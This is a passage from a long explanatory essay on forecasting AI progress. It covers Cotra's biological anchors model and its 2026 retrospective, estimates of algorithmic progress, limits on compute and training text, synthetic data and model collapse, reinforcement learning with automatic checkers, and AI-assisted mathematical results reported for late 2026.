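4. Scaling laws suggest that a network of that size needs about 10^13 training examples.
5. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP. After allowing for uncertainty, Cotra centred her estimate nearer 10^30.

Training examples may have to last much longer than a second. A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, but it may take months to judge how well a model has run a research project. Cotra called the amount of experience needed for one useful piece of feedback the effective horizon length, and multiplied her estimate of training computation by it. She didn't know which horizon was right, so she used three ranges. She then added three other estimates of training computation based on biology. The table gives the medians from Epoch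 AI's 2022 guide to her model and the weights reported in *Biological Anchors* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022).

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's calculation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with one parameter per byte of the human genome, feedback after years | 10^33 | 10% |
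| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP a second for 10^9 seconds does 10^24 FLOP in total, only a little more than GPT-3's training took. If that were enough, developers in 2020 should have been close to success, and they clearly weren't, so Cotra raised the median to 10^28 and gave the anchor little weight. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and 10^5 FLOP a second for each animal. The last figure is for a nematode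 worm, because worms far outnumber animals with larger brains.

At 2020 prices a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a run of 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, over a hundred times the world's annual output. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- Better algorithms would halve the FLOP required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of a FLOP would halve every 2.5 years, and level off after falling a millionfold.
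- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

A run of 10^33 FLOP becomes affordable in about 2041. Over 21 years, the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of 2^(21/2.5), or about 340, and the number of FLOP required falls by a factor of 2^7, or 128, if it halves every three years. The run then costs about $230 billion, which is within a budget that has doubled eight times, from $1 billion to $256 billion.

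Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements and found that the probability of the affordable run being large enough was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, later than 2041 because several anchors put a lot of probability on much larger runs. She rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model overstated the chances in the next few years, when regulation or shortages of suitable data might get in the way, and understated them for late in the century, when someone might have found a different route.

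Cotra warned that her quantitative estimates were "very much in flux", but the median seemed stable. When Alexander changed the weights, the spending limit, economic growth and the rates of improvement all at once, the median only moved to about 2065. Some of his changes moved the date earlier and others later. The fastest rate of algorithmic progress he tried halved the computing power needed every 18 months, which turned out to be much too slow.

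### The retrospective of 2026

Alexander returned to the model in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* By then, most forecasters he followed expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022. He asked why a model with mostly sound premises had produced a date that looked about twenty years too late.

He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of chips, and so had more or less predicted the wave of data centre construction. She had left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her large error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's estimate was 200%, a tripling.

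Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because she reasoned that researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear tests. She acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Later work found that the rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks such as AlexNet's because people have already found most of the improvements.

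Small differences in a growth rate have large effects over many orders of magnitude. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor g each year, closing a gap of n orders of magnitude takes

t = n / log10(g) years

The largest models in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, ten orders of magnitude less than a run of 10^33 FLOP. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, which would close the gap in 18 years. He puts actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, from 3.6-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency. At that rate, the gap would close in 9.7 years. A forecaster starting in 2020 would have given 2038 using the first rate and late 2029 using the second.

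The figure of 3.6 for the older models is probably too high. Alexander gives the same number for the actual growth of compute alone. In the calculation above, covering this gap took 21 years with Cotra's own inputs, which imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. Correcting the figure would make her error larger but wouldn't change its cause.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) added to Cotra's model a term for AI's own contribution to AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put newer inputs into Davidson's model, it gave about 2030. The new growth rates alone brought full automation of the economy only to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute that full automation would require from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks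 in AI research. That percentage is a guess with no basis in biology, so the 2030 date does not clearly vindicate the method.

Agreement with current opinion is weak evidence, since Crox chose the new inputs in 2025 and 2030 hasn't arrived. But the retrospective shows that one neglected input could shift the result by more than the whole argument about brains and worms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had already pointed to the problem, with two more years of data than Cotra had. He objected that she had entered the rates of improvement as single numbers. If she had given each one a range, the model would have spread its probability more widely. Instead it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast made in 2026.

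### The argument about the method

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, and thought its first builders would probably use a method that nobody yet knew. Estimates of how many parameters and examples a 2020 network would need might then describe features that the real system didn't have. Yudkowsky argued that even if Moravec was right about the brain, he had no way to predict when AGI would arrive, because he didn't know what people could do with a given amount of compute. Yudkowsky also suspected that a GPT-style network scaled to brain size would stop improving at a level "not much better" than GPT-4 would reach.

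Yudkowsky also objected that Cotra's forecast fit Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, under which forecasters always put powerful AI about thirty years away. The report appeared in 2020 and its median was 2050. He took this as a sign that the calculation had enough adjustable parts to produce whatever date seemed respectable.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky defended the report, which his own foundation had commissioned. He read it as setting a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. If developers can afford to build it by brute force in some year, someone will probably have built it by then, whether by brute force or a cheaper method. A new method would bring the date forward, so the possibility of one doesn't undermine the bound. Karnofsky also doubted that a new method would become dominant by 2040, since neural networks had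 produced most of the field's breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

He thought Platt's law was looser than Yudkowsky claimed, because past forecasts didn't fit it closely and people who used Cotra's model got medians from 15 to 40 years away. He also defended Moravec's 1988 prediction that AGI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, he thought Moravec's prediction was a good one for a technology that nobody knew how to build.

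The bounding argument is sound only if brute force would work at some affordable scale, which Yudkowsky denied. The evidence since then mostly favours Karnofsky. Models that descend from GPT-3 have gone far beyond GPT-4, although developers have changed the training so much that Yudkowsky's claim about the exact GPT design remains untested. But if the result is only an upper bound, it gives no reason to doubt someone who expects AGI much earlier, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Many readers took 2050 as a best guess, and Cotra had recommended using the result as a rough central estimate.

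The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made the narrower criticism that the report added little to its assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. He also noted in passing that its forecast for algorithms came from a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist overestimated how much chips mattered but was right that the result depended on one or two numbers to which Cotra had given little thought.

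In the retrospective, Alexander partly defended Cotra. Progress had come mostly from more compute, as she expected, and no new paradigm had replaced neural networks. The strange anchors had little effect on her forecast because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date.

Yudkowsky's supporters replied that this cancellation did not reassure them. The number of worms that have ever lived has no bearing on how to build AI, and a procedure that produces one irrelevant anchor may have produced others that merely look more sensible. Multiplying rough guesses can work well, but only if every guess has some connection to the truth. Five such guesses, each off by a factor of two, will typically give a product that is off by a factor of about five, since some of the errors offset one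 another.

They also argued that the paradigm had shifted. From 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, so a model could do better by using more compute when answering a question. GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4 but probably used less than ten times as much training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's model includes only training compute, so it omits gains from the compute used to answer questions.

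Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI found that the switch to early reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute. At 10.7-fold yearly growth, that is about one year of progress, far too little to explain an error of twenty years. Developers have extended the technique since then, so its total contribution is larger, but it would have to be equivalent to many orders of magnitude more compute to replace algorithms as the main explanation. Yudkowsky still had the better forecast. He had reasoned that AGI would come before 2050 either because neural networks succeeded quickly or because people found something else, and the first now looks likely.

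### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If one badly chosen number spoiled the forecast, it matters how well researchers know the correct value. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as the reduction in compute needed to reach the same ability. If a 2026 method needs a tenth of the compute that a 2025 method needed, software has improved tenfold.

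The simplest way to measure this is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it, and see how fast the compute they needed fell. Few companies publish their training compute, so each list is short, and an estimate based on only two models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, over a year.

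Researchers can also fit a statistical model that relates ability to compute and date across many systems. They count the improvement that compute doesn't explain as progress in algorithms. This method uses more of the data, but the usual version assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption can bias the estimate. If companies with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, the model attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if those companies tend to use less compute. By Whitfill's rough calculation, a widely used estimate from Epoch could be nine times too high.

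That estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, was a threefold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that it agrees with a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and with a threefold rate that researchers derived from falling prices. All three imply that the compute required halves every six to eight months. Other studies give higher figures, up to about 20-fold a year, and the uncertainty ranges run from 1.5-fold to 200-fold.

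A direct comparison of two models suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year, at the low end of the estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on the MMLU exam questions. Epoch's newsletter offers a guess of tenfold a year once reinforcement learning is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the ten orders of magnitude in the earlier example would take 12 years at the lower limit and 4.4 years at the upper.

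Forecasters count any gain that compute doesn't explain as "algorithmic progress", including gains from better training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If methods improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the gain came from better data.

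Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by comparing improvements in model recipes between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, with improvements in public text collections between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data accounted for most of the gain, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant. Beren also saw signs in 2025 that algorithms themselves were starting to contribute more. Reinforcement learning had begun to work on language models, partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward by chance, and large companies were adopting new designs and procedures for adjusting parameters.

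### Gains that grow with scale

The most detailed experiments point to a second explanation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to account for the estimate by Ho and colleagues that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In an ablation experiment, they replaced the improvements in a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

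Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over the older kind of network gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of two for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about three for data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result was a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

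They looked for the rest by training transformers and an older kind of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), at different sizes. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

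Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−p) for the old method and as C^(−q) for the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. The new method can then match the old one with less compute, by a factor that grows in proportion to C^(1 − p/q). If p and q were equal, the exponent would be zero and the factor would be the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They attributed the gains as follows:

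| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | Yes |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× | No |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. This total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and better data may explain some of the gap.

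The result also undermines the idea of a single yearly rate, because the rate depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose a company invents nothing and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The 2023 figure requires extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. A modest error in the slope for LSTMs would change the figure of 352 considerably, and few researchers have tuned LSTMs at scale, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. Their study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that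 abilities improved afterwards without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

The experiments still matter for forecasts because Cotra, Davidson and most of their successors treat compute and algorithms as separate inputs and multiply them. If the gains from algorithms come partly from growth in compute, a slowdown in compute slows both. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate for compute of 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate the 63% figure implies that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute grew only twofold a year, the advantage would grow by about 27% a year, and it would stop growing if compute did.

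If growth in compute slowed from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year, compute would take twice as long to grow by any given factor. A forecaster who assumes algorithms will keep improving threefold a year would then expect effective compute to grow 5.7-fold a year and close the gap of ten orders of magnitude in about 13 years. If all algorithmic progress depended on scale, it would also slow, to 1.7-fold a year, and closing the gap would take about 19 years. The actual time is probably between these, since data and reinforcement learning have brought gains that don't obviously need larger training runs.

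A shortage of compute could also make new ideas harder to find. An improvement that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, and many that look good in small models fail in large ones. Researchers can't tell which improvements will work at large scale without running large tests.

### The supply of compute

The largest training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only for a while. A company can devote more of its chips to one run or let the run last longer. But if the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year and the supply of chips grew only 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute would double about every two years. Companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

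People have predicted a shortage before. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold a year. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University calculated that, at that rate, a single run would soon cost more than the output of the US economy. They were right that the trend couldn't last. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had overestimated the growth, and that the trend may already have been ending when OpenAI published it. Yet compute kept growing several-fold a year, which was enough for the progress that followed.

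Sceptics also questioned whether more compute was still worth buying. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the headlines in late 2024 that declared scaling dead, and the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which many people found disappointing. The sceptics had noticed a real change in how developers used compute, but abilities kept rising as companies put more of their effort into reinforcement learning and reasoning.

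Most predictions about physical limits concern years still to come. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined electricity, chip production, data and the delays in moving information within a very large system. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* predicts that progress will slow between 2028 and 2031, if AGI hasn't arrived by then, because developers will run short of data and further growth will require new chip factories. These factories take years to build, so companies would have to commit the money well before they knew whether larger models would earn it back.

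## Data: the supply of human text and data that machines make

Under Chinchilla's scaling law, a model ten times as large needs ten times as much training text, most of which has so far come from people. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public text people have written and predicted that a single training run would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. People who think AI progress will stall for lack of data usually cite this estimate.

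### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues started from the number of web pages in Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion, with a plausible range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain, so the researchers repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from a plausible range for each. The median result was 510 trillion.

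They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and experiments with filters suggested that developers can use 10% to 40% of the text without making the model noticeably worse. Training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to about five times as much text. Using 20% of the text and multiplying by four for repetition gives about 400 trillion tokens. The researchers' own rounded figure for this effective stock is 300 trillion, and they were 90% confident that it lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

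The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in 2028, after log(40)/log(2.4), or about 4.2, years. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this projection with one based on the expected growth of compute. The combined projection also had a median of 2028, with an 80% chance that the year falls between 2026 and 2032.

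Because demand grows this fast, new supplies of text would only briefly delay the date when the stock runs out. Doubling the stock delays it by less than ten months. Private posts and messages would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but the researchers estimated that this would delay the date by only a year and a half, and using them would violate people's privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

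The size of the stock can be converted into a limit on compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so the formula C = 6ND becomes

C = 0.3D^2

With 300 trillion tokens, the training compute C is 0.3 × (3 × 10^14)^2, or about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. With 400 trillion tokens, C is about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, well over twice the stock.

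A developer who has used all the available text can still make the model larger. At 300 trillion tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected Chinchilla constants give a size penalty of 0.013 and a data penalty of 0.011. Making the model larger reduces only the size penalty. Even an infinitely large model would only match one trained with ample text and about 80 times the original compute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the runs that researchers used to fit the formula, but it agrees with Villalobos and colleagues, who found that larger models could provide gains equivalent to about two more orders of magnitude of compute before progress levelled off.

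### Where the forecast stands in 2026

An earlier version of the forecast, made by the same group in 2022, wrongly predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The group had assumed that good training data must be about half books, scientific papers and similar sources, and so counted only about 10 trillion tokens. The estimate of usable text rose as other researchers learned more about training. They found that carefully filtered web text could work better than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models could benefit from training on the same text more than once, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

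The 2024 forecast's range begins this year, but published figures suggest that developers are still well short of the limit. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists models whose parameters anyone can download, with releases up to February 2026. Its largest training set is the 40 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its newest large model on 33 trillion. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The largest disclosed sets were therefore ahead of the trend in 2025 and have since fallen behind it.

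Many leading companies don't disclose the size of their training sets. Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run in mid-2026. The best amount of text for that much compute is about 41 trillion tokens, according to the formula C = 0.3D^2. If training sets grew from that size at the old rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in another 2.3 years, in early 2029. That is later than the median but well within the range.

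Companies can also reach the limit earlier by overtraining, which means training on more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. DeepSeek's model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so training took about 10^25 FLOP. The best amount of text for that compute, according to the formula, is under 6 trillion tokens, about a sixth of what DeepSeek used. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes a model that uses every parameter for every token. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter would move the date to 2027, and that training on a hundred times the usual number would move it to 2025. The year 2025 has passed with no sign that anyone used the whole stock.

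Good text is already scarce enough that companies make an effort to get it. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of between a thousand and a million copies. The shortage is worse in some languages than others. Only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

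### Repeating and rewriting text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. The benefit usually shrinks after about four passes, and eventually the model learns almost nothing more from another pass. Developers can also have a language model rewrite the text, so that the new model trains on the same facts in different words.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, compared the two. They trained a model with 400 million parameters on only 0.8 billion tokens of human text, a tenth of what Chinchilla's rule recommends. A second model rephrased each document or turned it into another form, such as questions and answers. They trained this rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding clear writing, faithfulness to the source, and material that the first model had not yet learned. Whenever the first model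 stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and produced a new batch of text.

Repeating the 0.8 billion tokens until the model stopped improving worked as well as one pass through 6.6 billion tokens of new human text. With rewriting, they worked as well as 34.1 billion new tokens, or 5.2 times as many. The gain was 3.7-fold for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4-fold for one with 2 billion. For both of these models, rewritten text did slightly better on average than an equal quantity of new human text.

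That last result probably overstates the method's benefit. The average came from nine tests, most of them question-and-answer exams, which resemble one of the forms the rewriter produced. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, models trained on new human text scored higher at every size. The largest model was also very small by 2026 standards. Still, the experiment is good evidence that developers who only repeat text could get much more out of it, and a threefold gain at full scale would push the forecast date back by over a year.

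When Yu and Xiong removed the reward for faithfulness, the gain fell from 5.2-fold to 2.1-fold. Before training, only 35% of the rewriter's questions and answers were faithful to the source, mostly because it gave answers that the document didn't support. After training, 96% were faithful.

Developers now use large amounts of machine-made text, and a growing number disclose how much. The table combines entries from the tracker with one from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models.

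| Model | Date | Training tokens | Machine-made tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | None from other language models |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 10 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Trinity Large | November 2025 | 17 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 25 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, smaller models | November 2026 | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion |

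K2-Horizon's developers did not check most of its machine-made text for correctness. They did not compare the mathematical solutions with correct answers or run the computer code. They removed obvious defects, such as text that repeats in a loop, but decided that stricter checking would discard too much text and make the rest less varied. Variety was their main concern because machine-made text easily falls into a few repetitive patterns at a scale of trillions of tokens.

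### Model collapse

The best-known objection to machine-made data is that errors build up when models learn from the output of earlier models. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse". They found that a model trained repeatedly on such output loses information about the original human text, starting with its rarest features, and its writing becomes more uniform and less realistic.

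A simple example shows why rare things disappear first when models train on other models' output. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every thousand sentences people write, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the model generates a thousand sentences, the chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a second model that is trained on those sentences and simply matches its training data will never produce the phrase, and neither will any model trained on its output. Real language models assign a little probability to things they haven't seen, so they lose the phrase more slowly.

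In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that experiments of this kind usually discard the old data in each generation, whereas in practice new text is added to it. In a simple statistical model, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if the data accumulate. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models. In June 2026 Caswell reported in *The internet is full of AI slop* on another study, in which even tiny amounts of human data seemed to prevent collapse.

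Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion. In their mathematical model, a fixed share of poor synthetic data keeps the error above a certain level, however much of the same mixture is added. This is a weaker kind of collapse, since AI models don't get worse with each generation, but it would still stop a developer from getting better results just by generating more text.

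The web now mixes human and AI text. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran an AI detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. The detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. It makes mistakes, but it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so most of the increase is probably real. The older human pages are still online, so the web is more like Gerstgrasser's experiments, where new data was added to the old, than Shumailov's, where it replaced the old. Developers can also filter what they collect. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and template-based pages to reduce the risk of model collapse.

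Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, accepted that synthetic data had worked in mathematics and programming but doubted that it could make up for the shortage of human text. They warned of collapse, and also pointed out that nobody can verify the quality of machine-made text on open-ended subjects and that such text under-represents unusual expressions and minority cultures. Collapse looks like the least serious of these problems in 2026, because developers know how to avoid it. The difficulty of verification, which was central to Floridi's forecast, has mattered more.

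### Floridi's argument about rules

Floridi sorted data by the rules that produce it.

| Kind of data | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Someone records what happened | Hospital scans; the games of chess masters |
| Hybrid | A machine makes new data under limits learned from historical data | Realistic faces of people who don't exist |
| Synthetic | A machine makes the data from the rules of the activity alone | AlphaZero's games against itself |

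His example of hybrid data was the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network is given no real images and learns only from the second network's classifications. Those classifications depend on real images, so the images the first network makes are partly historical data. Rewritten web text is hybrid in the same sense, as is most machine-made text in 2026 training sets.

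Fully synthetic data requires what Floridi called constitutive rules, which create an activity and fix every legal move in it. Chess has such rules, and a computer that has them can produce any legal game. Football has only constraining rules, which limit what players may do in an activity that existed before anyone wrote the rules down. Nobody could work out from those rules how a tired defender will move or how a wet ball will bounce.

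Floridi's claim that AI would become the best player therefore applied only to activities that people could turn into games with constitutive rules. He called this conversion ludification and expected AI researchers to push hard for it. But he said it might never be possible for the growth of brain tumours. Doctors know some general principles about how these tumours grow but not the exact rules, so a machine can't generate tumour data as good as observations of real tumours.

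His evidence was AlphaZero. Earlier chess programs had relied on human knowledge, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a database of grandmasters' games. AlphaZero used no human games and learned from 44 million practice games of its own, played at about 1,400 a second. That was seven times as many games as a large reference collection held from the whole history of chess. AlphaZero also learned shogi (Japanese chess) in 12 hours and Go in 13 days.

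Before each move, a search program looks ahead from the position, and uses the network's probability for each legal move and its estimate of who will win to decide which lines to explore. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. When the game ends, the training program adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)^2 − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, π is the share of the search devoted to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. The network gets better at predicting the winner and at choosing the moves that the search explored most. This improves the next search, and the cycle continues for millions of games.

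Chess has three advantages for this method that Floridi's condition leaves out. Its rules determine who won as well as which moves are legal. A computer can play a game in a fraction of a second. A player that competes against itself always faces an equally strong opponent, so the games stay hard enough to learn from. An activity could have constitutive rules and lack any of these advantages.

### Learning from automatic checks

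Mathematics is the best test of Floridi's claim outside board games. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. These rules are constitutive because they determine which proofs are valid, but they don't identify the theorems worth proving. A machine that took legal steps at random would endlessly produce true but useless statements.

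Programs are harder to check, because the definition of a programming language determines which programs are legal but not which ones do what their users want. Developers approximate what users want with a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the correct outputs. A test suite covers only some of the possible inputs. If it tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that has memorised those three answers will pass even if it can't sort any other list.

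Developers use such checks to train language models in a loop. DeepSeek uses a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which its researchers introduced in 2024. In outline, it works like this:

1. The training program gives the model a problem, such as a theorem to prove or a function to write.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ.
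3. A proof checker or test suite scores each attempt, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass is then worth +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
5. It raises the probability of every token in the attempts with positive values and lowers it in the others, with a limit on how far any probability can move in one step.
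6. The adjusted model tries the next problem.

No person has to write or judge a solution. But if all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups. If it solves the problem 50% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups teach it nothing. AlphaZero got well-matched opponents automatically, but developers have to find problems of the right difficulty for a model that keeps improving.

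Pretraining on human text remains necessary because a model with random parameters would essentially never write a valid proof of an interesting theorem, so it would never receive a reward. A model trained on human mathematics sometimes succeeds, and the loop can build on those successes. In Floridi's terms the resulting data is hybrid, because the checker's rules are constitutive but the attempts start from what people have written. Some narrow fields are exceptions. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from machine-made examples.

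### The mathematical results of late 2026

Floridi's claim implies that AI should become the best player in mathematics, and by the end of 2026 this had partly come true, sooner than most forecasters had expected. In September, AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that this can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) also describes their proof, with Matei Coiculescu, of the same result for the related Euler equations.

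In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies other central conjectures, including Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

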